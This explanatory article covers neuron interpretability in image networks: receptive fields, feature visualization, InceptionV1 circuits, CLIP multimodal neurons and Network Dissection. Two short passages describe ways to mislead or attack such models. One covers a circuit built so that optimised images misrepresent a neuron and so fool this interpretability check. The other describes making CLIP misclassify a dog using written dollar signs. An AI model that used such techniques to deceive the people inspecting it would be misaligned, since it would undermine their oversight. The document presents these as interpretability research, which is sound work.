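# What neurons in deep networks respond to from layer to layer, and whether knowledge graphs can name it

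## Neurons, layers and the idea of a ladder from edges to objects

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple calculations. The calculations are arranged in layers, each working on the results of the one before it. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers used in these calculations, adjusting them until the outputs are good. The finished network contains no description of what its intermediate results mean.

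A popular account of image networks describes their layers as a ladder, in which early layers detect edges and colours, later ones detect textures and parts of objects, and the last ones detect whole objects. Some researchers want to name what each layer detects using a knowledge graph, a store of facts that a program can search, but whether that can work depends on what the layers contain.

### What a neuron computes

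A neuron is one unit of a layer. It takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input.

In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a toy layer with three neurons and the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its activation is (0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6), or about 0.67. The third has only negative weights, and its sum is about −3.02, which the ReLU turns into zero. Without the ReLU or another nonlinear function between layers, each output of a hundred-layer network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs.

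If an image neuron had a separate weight for every pixel, the network would have to learn to detect vertical edges separately at each place where one can appear. A convolution avoids this by applying one small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. For example, a 3×3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a patch of even brightness, the weighted pixel values sum to 0. Where dark pixels (value 0) on the left meet bright ones (value 1) on the right, the sum is 3. A neuron with this filter responds to vertical edges anywhere in the image, as long as the bright side is on the right.

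The result is a map with one activation per position. In image networks, "neuron" usually means the filter together with its map, which many people call a channel. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers instead use the word for a single position in the map. Two papers may seem to disagree about how many neurons a network has because they define the word differently.

A filter in the second layer takes the maps of all the first-layer neurons as input, so it can respond to a corner by combining a vertical edge with a horizontal one just beside it. The phrase "features built from features" refers to this kind of combination.

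### Why later neurons cover more of the image

The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the input that can affect its activation. It tends to grow with depth, and the growth can be calculated. For example, a network might start with a 3×3 convolution, followed by a 2×2 pooling step with stride 2 and another 3×3 convolution. Pooling replaces each block of activations with one number, often the largest, and a stride of 2 means the block moves two positions at a time.

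Along one side of the image, an activation in the first convolution depends on 3 pixels. The pooling step combines two neighbouring activations, which cover pixels 1–3 and 2–4, so its output depends on 4 pixels. The last convolution combines three neighbouring pooled outputs. Because of the stride, these cover pixels 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8, so its output depends on 8 pixels. In two dimensions, that is 64 pixels, compared with 9 for the first convolution.

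*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output. With $k_l$ for the width of the filter or pooling block in layer $l$, and $s_i$ for the stride of layer $i$, the receptive field after $L$ layers is

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

In the example, this is 1 + 2 + 1 + (2 × 2) = 8. Each stride multiplies the contribution of every later layer, so the receptive field widens quickly in practice.

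So part of the ladder is guaranteed before training, because a neuron that depends on a 3-pixel window cannot respond to a wheel 60 pixels across. But the window size only limits what a neuron can detect. A neuron with a window as wide as the image might compute only average brightness. Depth doesn't always widen the window either. If all the filters are 1×1, the formula gives a receptive field of one pixel for any number of layers.

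### Where the ladder came from

The idea of a ladder from edges to objects is older than deep networks. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single brain cells in anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". A simple cell typically responded best to a slit or an edge of light at one orientation and in one place, and turning a slit by more than five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells, classed as "complex", also needed a particular orientation, but their responses depended far less on where in the receptive field the light fell.

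To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from a set of simple cells that share an orientation and have slightly shifted positions, so that an edge anywhere in the region excites at least one of them. They called the scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally. They also noticed that complex cells are in one sense less selective than the cells that feed them, which later accounts of the ladder tend to leave out. The step from simple to complex cells adds tolerance to position rather than producing a more elaborate pattern.

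In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned the scheme into a working computer model, with layers of "S-cells" (after simple cells) alternating with layers of "C-cells" (after complex cells). S-cells learned to respond to particular patterns. Each C-cell took input from a group of S-cells that responded to the same pattern at neighbouring positions, and it responded whenever any of them did. Receptive fields grew from layer to layer until each C-cell in the last layer covered the whole input. After the network was trained on a set of unlabelled patterns, each pattern excited exactly one C-cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared on the input. Fukushima acknowledged that the Hubel–Wiesel hierarchy did not hold in its original form, since some complex cells receive signals directly from the relay station below the cortex, but kept it as a description of the main stream of information.

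Deep learning researchers adopted both the layered architecture and the account of what its layers do. In a review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described a first layer that detects edges, a second that detects arrangements of edges, a third that may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and further layers that detect objects as combinations of parts. They also described the same trade-off between selectivity and tolerance. A good network must give the same label to two photographs of a Samoyed dog in different poses, but tell a Samoyed from a white wolf in the same pose, even though the dog and the wolf may look more alike pixel by pixel.

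The idea of a ladder is often paired with a second idea, that single cells stand for single things. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of this second idea in perception back to recordings from the 1950s. In its strongest form, it puts a cell for a friend's face at the top of the hierarchy. A well-known 2005 report described a human brain cell that fired for photographs of the actor Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the report, has since come to doubt that line of work, as Feucht and Bau note.

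### How well the layers match the visual cortex

Once image networks worked, neuroscientists could test whether their layers resemble the stages of visual processing in the brain. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, scanned the brain of one person looking at photographs and identified which of a network's eight layers best predicted the response of each small cube of the visual cortex. The average best-predicting layer rose from 1.8 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in an area that responds to objects. This matches the order of the brain's visual areas, but the steps between the first three are small, and only 13% of the cubes were predictable enough to include.

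Later networks match the order of the brain's visual areas less closely. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) measured how consistently the order of layers in 29 image networks follows the order of visual areas, using scans from three people. AlexNet, the simple eight-layer network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, scored 0.42, while the far more accurate ResNet-152-v2 scored 0.14. Predicting one person's brain from another's, which gives a rough upper limit, scored 0.59. Across the 29 networks, the score fell as accuracy rose (r = −0.73). A likely reason is that networks such as ResNet have skip connections, which carry early results past several layers, so late layers contain a good deal of early information. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) still found early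 layers matching V1 and late ones matching regions towards the front of the brain in DINOv3, a large recent network trained without labels. But the correlation between a region's distance from V1 and its best-fitting layer was only 0.38.

Two other experiments question what such a match means. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) replaced a layer's activations with translated brain activity and checked whether the network could still name the object. For every visual area they tested, even V1, this worked best in late layers. They suspect that higher areas send information about the object back down to lower ones. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained a network with a separate branch for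 each of the areas V1 to V4. It predicted brain activity about as well as an ordinary network with one path. Its receptive fields still grew from V1 to V4, but the features for the later areas did not need more steps of processing than those for the earlier ones. The idea of a ladder has a basis in research on the brain, but that research cannot establish that a particular network has one unless someone examines the network's layers.

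### Knowledge graphs and ontologies

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items. Two facts are enough to show the kind of thing it holds:

- wheel – part of – car
- car – is a – vehicle

An ontology is the formal vocabulary behind such a graph. It lists the classes (wheel, car, vehicle), the relations ("is a", "part of") and rules for how they connect. One rule might be that "is a" links chain together, so if a taxi is a car and a car is a vehicle, a taxi is a vehicle. Another might be that any part of a car is part of a vehicle. With these, a program can infer facts that nobody entered and avoid false conclusions, such as that a wheel is a vehicle.

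A "part of" link leads from a wheel to something bigger that contains it, while an "is a" link leads from a car to something more general, such as a vehicle. The car and the vehicle in a photograph occupy exactly the same pixels. The ladder from edges to parts to objects is a "part of" ladder, and growing receptive fields give some reason to expect one, but no reason to expect "vehicle" in a later layer than "car". This matters for any proposal to label the layers from a knowledge graph, because the classifications in such graphs consist mostly of "is a" links.

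### Three claims that people run together

Talk of a ladder usually bundles three claims:

1. The complexity claim: neurons in later layers respond to more complex features than neurons in earlier ones.
2. The single-neuron claim: individual neurons stand for concepts that people have a name for, such as "striped", "wheel" or "kitchen".
3. The classification claim: successive layers match successive levels of a human classification, such as vehicle, car and taxi.

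Testing the first of these needs a definition of complexity. Güçlü and van Gerven made pictures of what the features in each layer respond to and used the compressed file size of the pictures. St-Yves and colleagues count how many nonlinear steps a feature requires. This can be fewer than the number of steps the network takes, since a neuron in layer 20 always comes after twenty steps, even if one step could have computed the same thing.

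The complexity claim could be true on its own. A network's last layers might reliably tell cars from lorries, but only through a pattern spread over hundreds of polysemantic neurons, meaning that each also responds to unrelated things. Its features would grow more complex with depth, but no single neuron could be accurately named after one concept. And if the network separated all its categories at once in the final layer, no earlier layer would correspond to a broader class.

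The single-neuron claim can hold even in a network with only one layer. If that layer has 26 neurons, each matched to the shape of one printed letter, every neuron has a perfect name, but there are no later layers in which complexity could rise or levels of a classification could appear.

To illustrate the classification claim, suppose a library marks each book's subject with a coloured sticker on the spine and its subfield with a second sticker below. A network could identify the subject in its first layer and the subfield in its next without detecting anything more complex than a patch of colour. It could also spread each decision over all the neurons in a layer, so that no single neuron represented "history" or "chemistry".

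Real image classifiers raise a further difficulty about the order of categories. The network that LeCun and colleagues use as an illustration ends in scores for dog breeds such as Samoyed, Papillon and Pomeranian. If such a network represents "dog" and "animal" separately at all, it may well do so in an earlier layer than the breeds. A classification that runs from the specific to the general would then match the layers only in reverse.

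## Evidence from the images that excite neurons most

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually start with images that activate it strongly. They can collect such images from a set of photographs, trace an activation back to the pixels that caused it, or generate a new image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible.

### Collecting photographs

A program runs thousands of photographs, called the probing dataset, through the trained network and keeps those that activate one neuron most, often the top nine. It then crops each of these to the neuron's receptive field. If all nine crops show wheels, "wheel" is a reasonable first guess at what the neuron responds to.

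The guess can still be wrong. Wheels are usually on roads, so the neuron may be responding to tarmac. The crops may also show only part of what excites it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen and Yosinski, 2016) gives the example of an output neuron for "grocery store", which has to respond to both rows of produce and a shopfront. If the nine strongest photographs all show produce, they give no sign that the neuron also responds to shopfronts. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, adds that the most revealing image may not be in the dataset.

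*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) merges the crops into one weighted average instead of showing them side by side. The average is sharp if the crops look alike and blurred if they vary. Some neurons gave clear pictures of dog faces, human faces, cars or flowers, while others gave no identifiable shape. The recognisable objects appeared in several layers, at larger sizes in later ones. This is consistent with receptive fields growing from layer to layer, but not with each kind of thing having its own layer.

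### Tracing an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, worked with an eight-layer network much like AlexNet, which they had trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their method starts from a single activation, sets all others in its layer to zero and runs the network's steps in reverse:

1. Undo the pooling. The program has recorded where the largest number in each block stood. If a block held 1, 7, 3 and 2, the 7 goes back to its own place and the other three become zero.
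2. Replace any negative numbers with zero, as the ReLU does.
3. Apply the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each activation back over the positions that fed into it.

Repeating this down to the input gives a picture that resembles a fragment of the original photograph and highlights the structures that contributed most to the activation. The nine crops that most strongly activated one neuron in layer 5 had little in common, but the projections showed that the neuron was responding to the grass in the background.

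The first layer needs no projection, because its filters act directly on pixels and can simply be drawn. In image networks they are mostly edge filters at various angles and contrasts between colours. For the other convolutional layers, Zeiler and Fergus projected the top nine activations of randomly chosen neurons:

- Layer 2 responded to corners and to other combinations of edges and colours.
- Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text.
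- Layer 4 was more specific to particular categories, with neurons for dog faces and birds' legs.
- Layer 5 responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

Much of what people now say about how neurons' responses change from layer to layer comes from these descriptions. They are more trustworthy than descriptions of hand-picked neurons because the neurons were chosen at random, but they are summaries made by eye, and they cover only one network. Layer 5 is described as responding to "whole objects", but it includes the neuron that responds to grass.

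Zeiler and Fergus also measured how useful each layer's activations are for recognising objects. They trained a simple classifier on one layer at a time and tested it on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. Accuracy was 25% with layer 1, 46% with layer 3, 66% with layer 5 and 72% with layer 7. Later layers therefore make object categories easier to separate, but the test didn't measure what single neurons respond to.

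A second experiment makes the individual layers look less important. In their copy of AlexNet, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 18% of photographs. When they trained a version without layers 3 and 4, where textures and parts are supposed to appear, the figure rose only to 22%. Leaving out layers 6 and 7 as well raised it to 50%. The network needed a certain depth, but it lost little when only layers 3 and 4 were missing.

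Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet. They saw that its first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail and that this layer's large stride caused artefacts in the second layer. They shrank the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and halved the stride, and the error fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

### Generating an image from noise

Optimisation does without photographs. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels so that the neuron's activation rises. Write $a(x)$ for the activation on image $x$, usually averaged over all positions in the neuron's map. The gradient of $a$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic update:

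$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

In practice, this alone fails. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that it produces images full of fine-grained noise to which the network responds strongly, though nothing like them occurs in real life. Pooling and strides seem to be part of the cause, because they leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. To get a readable picture, researchers subtract a penalty for unnatural images, called a regulariser:

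$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The choice of $\lambda$ can change which image scores highest. Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, and $R$ adds up the squared differences between neighbours. The stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 have a penalty of 3, and the single edge 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 for the stripes and 4 for the edge. With $\lambda = 0$, the stripes score higher, 5 to 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the edge scores higher, 3 to 2. Someone looking at the highest-scoring image would call the same neuron a stripe detector in the first case and an edge detector in the second.

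*Feature Visualization* describes three common kinds of regulariser:

- Penalties on fine detail, like the one above, remove noise but also discourage genuine edges.
- Random shifts, small rotations and changes of size at each step favour patterns that still excite the neuron after being moved a little.
- A second network that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic results, but then it is hard to tell which details came from the neuron and which from the second network.

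A newer technique fixes how much coarse and fine detail the image contains and optimises only how that detail is arranged. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it in explaining a classifier's decisions in words.

Optimisation can separate what excites a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. If a neuron responds to wheels and ignores roads, adding a road would not increase its response, so the optimisation does not favour adding one. But a single optimised image can be as one-sided as nine photographs. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images at once, rewarding differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. The photographs that excited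 it were consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

### The catalogue of InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used photographs and optimised images to study InceptionV1, a classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Its first layer consists mostly of edge and colour-contrast filters. Many second-layer neurons respond to an edge whichever side is darker, much like Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. Neurons for short lines, corners and tiny curves appear in the third layer, and neurons for small circles and triangles in the fourth. The fifth layer has neurons for fur, eyes, small heads and the boundaries between objects, but still has plain colour detectors. Neurons for dog heads, wheels and cars appear in later layers.

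The most careful work concerns curve detectors, a family of neurons in the fifth layer that each respond to curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Two came from looking at the images that activate them strongly. Two more came from showing the network artificial curves and rotated photographs. As a photograph turned, one detector gradually stopped responding and its neighbour started. The last three came from the weights: those leading into the neurons, those leading out of them, and a set that the team wrote by hand and that largely reproduced the originals' behaviour.

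Some neurons have a clear function but no everyday name. "High-low frequency detectors" respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other is smooth, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. A knowledge graph of ordinary objects would have no good label for these detectors. Olah and colleagues had not expected them, but found them, along with curve detectors, in four different image networks. Other neurons respond to a mixture of things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

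### How wheels and windows make a car detector

The weights between two layers can explain how a feature forms. In a convolution, a small grid of weights connects each neuron in the earlier layer to each neuron in the later one, so the earlier neuron can raise the later one's activation through a positive weight at one position and lower it through a negative weight at another.

One of the car detectors in InceptionV1 takes much of its input from three neurons in the previous layer, which respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise its activation if they are at the top of its receptive field and lower it if they are at the bottom. Wheels do the reverse. Car bodies raise it, most strongly at the bottom. Some invented weights make the arithmetic visible:

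| Earlier neuron | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +1 | −1 |
| Car body | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +1 |

Suppose each part gives an activation of 2 wherever it appears. For an upright car, with windows at the top and the body and wheels at the bottom, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. For an upside-down car, the windows contribute −2, the body +1 and the wheels −2, so the sum is −3, which the ReLU turns into zero. A neuron that only counted car parts would give both pictures the same score. A bicycle, with wheels at the bottom and no other car parts, would score 2.

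This is good evidence for a "part of" ladder, at least in one place. The connections match facts that a knowledge graph might hold, such as "wheel – part of – car", though the graph would not normally record that the wheels belong below the windows. The match ends in the next layer, where Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs.

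In another of their circuits, one set of neurons responds over several layers to dog heads facing left and another set to dog heads facing right, and each set lowers the other's activation. A later neuron responds to heads facing either way, so its pattern depends less on direction than theirs but is no more elaborate. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed the same kind of step from simple to complex cells.

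### Neurons for photographs, drawings and words

The features in InceptionV1 are still visual. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports more abstract features in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One neuron in its second-to-last layer responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character and an image of the word "spider". It closely resembles the "Halle Berry" cell in the human brain, although nobody designed it to. By contrast, the paper describes a person detector in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

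The Spider-Man neuron also responds to real spiders, grouping the two by association. An "is a" classification would put them on different branches, because a spider is an animal and Spider-Man is a fictional character. Other neurons also group by association. There is no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but one for the television series *Friends* responds to her. A finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by exciting that neuron with written dollar signs.

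These groupings can also make a short name misleading. OpenAI reports that a neuron it labelled "Middle East" has an association with terrorism, which nobody would learn from the label. Some concepts have no neuron of their own. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information is in a pattern across many neurons.

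### Can people predict what a neuron will respond to?

If these images explain a neuron, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw images that strongly excited a neuron and images that gave it a very low activation. They then chose which of two new photographs excited the neuron more, so guessing would be right half the time.

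Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials when they learned from optimised images, and in 92% when they learned from ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They also answered nearly four seconds faster with the photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph.

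Photographs helped more in most layers. People familiar with such networks did no better than beginners. Neurons that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier to predict than random ones, which is evidence against the common suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

The test was deliberately easy, however, because one of the two new photographs came from the top of the neuron's activation range and the other from the bottom. Borowski and colleagues describe their figures as an approximate upper limit. Participants could also choose correctly without identifying the correct concept. Someone who believed the fur neuron detected dog heads would usually still choose the dog over the teapot. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

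Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a similar experiment on nine image networks. Neither a bigger network nor a bigger training set improved people's predictions, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Researchers may therefore find newer networks harder to interpret than the catalogue of InceptionV1 suggests.

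### Optimised images that mislead

In 2009, the method's inventors hoped that an optimised image would give "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which quotes them, shows that this can fail completely. It adds a small circuit to a trained classifier. The circuit distinguishes photographs from optimised images, which is easy because they look so different. For a photograph, it passes on the neuron's original response, but for an optimised image it passes on the response to some unrelated pattern. The neuron's optimised image therefore shows whatever the circuit's builder chose, even though the neuron responds to photographs as before.

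Nobody deliberately builds such a circuit into an ordinary network, so the demonstration alone proves only that an optimised image can be unrelated to a neuron's normal behaviour. But the same work found a milder version of the problem in unmodified networks, where optimised images and photographs produced very different activations in the intermediate layers. An optimised image can thus strongly activate a neuron through intermediate activations that rarely occur in normal use.

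Recent work tries to improve the method by making the images more natural. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularisers introduce their own biases, and that steering an image generator with a written prompt loses information when an image is turned into a prompt. Its alternative, EnergyDPS, aims to raise the activation while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. This should narrow the gap between synthetic and natural images that the deceptive circuit relied on. But realistic images are also easier to believe, and some of their realism comes from the image generator.

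### What the strongest images leave out

Images that strongly activate a neuron are a good source of candidate meanings for it, but finding a candidate for one neuron tells us little about how many neurons have such a meaning. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimates that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". They understood about 80% of neurons in the early layers, so the share must have been much lower in the later layers, where neurons are supposed to respond to objects and abstract ideas. OpenAI calls most neurons in one version of CLIP readily interpretable, but that is also a judgement from looking at images. Measuring how common nameable neurons are requires fixing a list of concepts and a scoring rule before looking.

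The images that excite a neuron most also don't show what it responds to at weak and medium activations. The 2017 study of averaged crops found that some neurons are active for almost every image, while others respond to only a small share. The top nine photographs look equally convincing for both. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues noticed that a neuron sometimes responds to distinctly different things at medium and strong activations. The invented car detector above would have an activation of 2 for a bicycle, so a program that labelled every positive activation "car" would mislabel bicycles.

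The images also don't show whether a neuron matters to the network's answer. For a photograph of a car, Zeiler and Fergus found that the most active neuron in layer 5 responded to the lettering on the car's side. But when they covered different parts of the photograph with a grey square, they found that the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. A more direct test is to remove a neuron and see what errors the network makes. When Olah's team removed InceptionV1's detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

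## Evidence from scoring neurons against labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted nameable neurons with a program that compares every neuron in a network with the same 1,197 concepts and applies the same cut-off to all of them.

### How Network Dissection scores a neuron

The probing dataset, Broden, merges several collections of photographs in which people had labelled pixels by what they show. Its concepts include 11 colours, 47 textures, 584 objects and 468 scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

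For each neuron, the program works through four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. Measure how far the active pixels overlap with the pixels labelled with each concept.

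The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. With $M_k(x)$ for the pixels of image $x$ where neuron $k$ is active, and $L_c(x)$ for those labelled with concept $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 150, and the two overlap on 50. Together they cover 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200 = 0.25. The neuron is named after its highest-scoring concept, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

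The 0.04 threshold is low. If a neuron and a concept cover 100 pixels each, they pass it by sharing only 8 (8/192 ≈ 0.042). *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best published examples reach only 0.30. In ResNet, which had the most detectors, only a small share of neurons pass 0.04, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any neuron. The paper adds that overlap cannot show whether the network uses a neuron for the matched concept. Showing that would take an ablation.

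However, the scores are low partly because the threshold makes every neuron active at 0.5% of positions, whatever it responds to. A concept that covers 10% of the pixels therefore cannot score much above 0.05, even if every active pixel lies inside it. A neuron that responded perfectly to a concept covering 0.01% of the pixels would score about 0.02 at best, because most of its active pixels would have to lie outside the concept.

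A neuron with a modest score can still be a good detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that scored 0.09 for "airplane" in VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained to recognise scenes. The training set had labels such as "runway" and "hangar" but none for aeroplanes. On photographs from a different collection, the neuron's activation alone told aircraft from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing layers and networks than for judging how well one neuron fits its name.

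The program's labels are least reliable in the early layers. Raters looked at the images that most activated each neuron in a copy of AlexNet trained on scenes. Among the neurons that people could interpret, they accepted the program's label for 37% in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted descriptions written by people for 82% and 91% in the same layers.

### How the mix changes with depth

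Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the interpretable neurons in AlexNet's five convolutional layers by kind of concept:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
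| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable neurons | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colours and textures make up 96% of the interpretable neurons in the first layer and 18% in the fifth, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. This supports the complexity claim better than descriptions made by eye, because it covers whole layers. But every layer has neurons for more than one kind of concept. The third has 44 for colours, 64 for textures and 109 for objects, and textures are most numerous in the fourth.

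The supposed stage for parts, between textures and objects, is hard to find. Neurons for parts make up at most about 8% of any layer, and they first appear in the third layer, where object neurons are already common. In VGG-16, however, parts peak slightly earlier than objects. Neurons two layers before the last convolutional layer matched 25 kinds of part and 28 kinds of object, while those in the last convolutional layer matched 22 and 51.

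The mix also depends on what the network has learned to do. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), an earlier study that relied on human descriptions, compared a network trained to recognise scenes with one trained to recognise objects. The scene network had more neurons for objects, although it was trained without object labels. The object network had more neurons for parts, with the largest share around the fourth layer. A network seems to develop neurons for the components of whatever it has to recognise, so neurons at the same depth can respond to different kinds of concept in two networks with the same design.

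Other training tasks also change which kinds of detectors a network develops. Some networks learn from unlabelled images through an invented task, such as putting the pieces of a cut-up picture back in order. Zhou and colleagues found many texture detectors in these networks but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. When the researchers took a network trained to recognise objects and retrained it on scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in its fifth layer kept their label, while one of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

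The order is different again in a network that generates images. In 2020, Bau and colleagues examined a generator with 15 convolutional layers that turns random numbers into pictures of kitchens. Its neurons matched the most objects and parts in the middle layers rather than at the end, because the last layers produce pixels.

Newer classifiers had a larger number of distinct detectors in their last convolutional layer, with the most in ResNet and the fewest in AlexNet. But the count rises with the number of neurons available, and VGG had the most distinct detectors as a share of the layer's neurons. The higher counts therefore may not conflict with the experiments in which people predicted responses in newer networks no better than in GoogLeNet.

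### Mixing the neurons of a layer

The activations of a layer with 256 neurons form a point in a space with 256 axes, one per neuron. If the layer's information is spread evenly through this space, any other set of directions would match as many concepts as the axes do. The original Network Dissection study tested this by rotating the space.

A case with two neurons shows what a rotation does. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 for wheels and 0 for grass, and neuron B the reverse. Two new neurons mix them:

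- A′ = 0.6A + 0.8B
- B′ = −0.8A + 0.6B

A′ is 0.6 and B′ is −0.8 for a wheel, while A′ is 0.8 and B′ is 0.6 for grass. A′ now responds to both, so neither name fits it. But 0.6A′ − 0.8B′ equals the original A, so no information is lost, and a later layer with suitably adjusted weights can compute everything it could before.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to all 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it less. In a follow-up study, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above the rotated layer to check that its output was still usable. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original. So a layer can hold all the information needed to recognise scenes without having many nameable neurons, and training must have done something extra to line concepts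 up with single neurons.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They gave a layer's activations random weights (a random direction in activation space) and collected the images with the largest weighted sums. For both handwritten digits and photographs, these images had as much in common as the images that most strongly activated a single neuron. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

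Both results can be true because they concern different parts of the data. Szegedy and colleagues judged only the images that scored highest along each direction, whereas Network Dissection scores a neuron on the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues give an example where the two methods lead to different conclusions about the same direction, a mixture of neurons. Its top images all showed heads and looked highly consistent, but its IoU for "head" was lower than that of the best single neuron.

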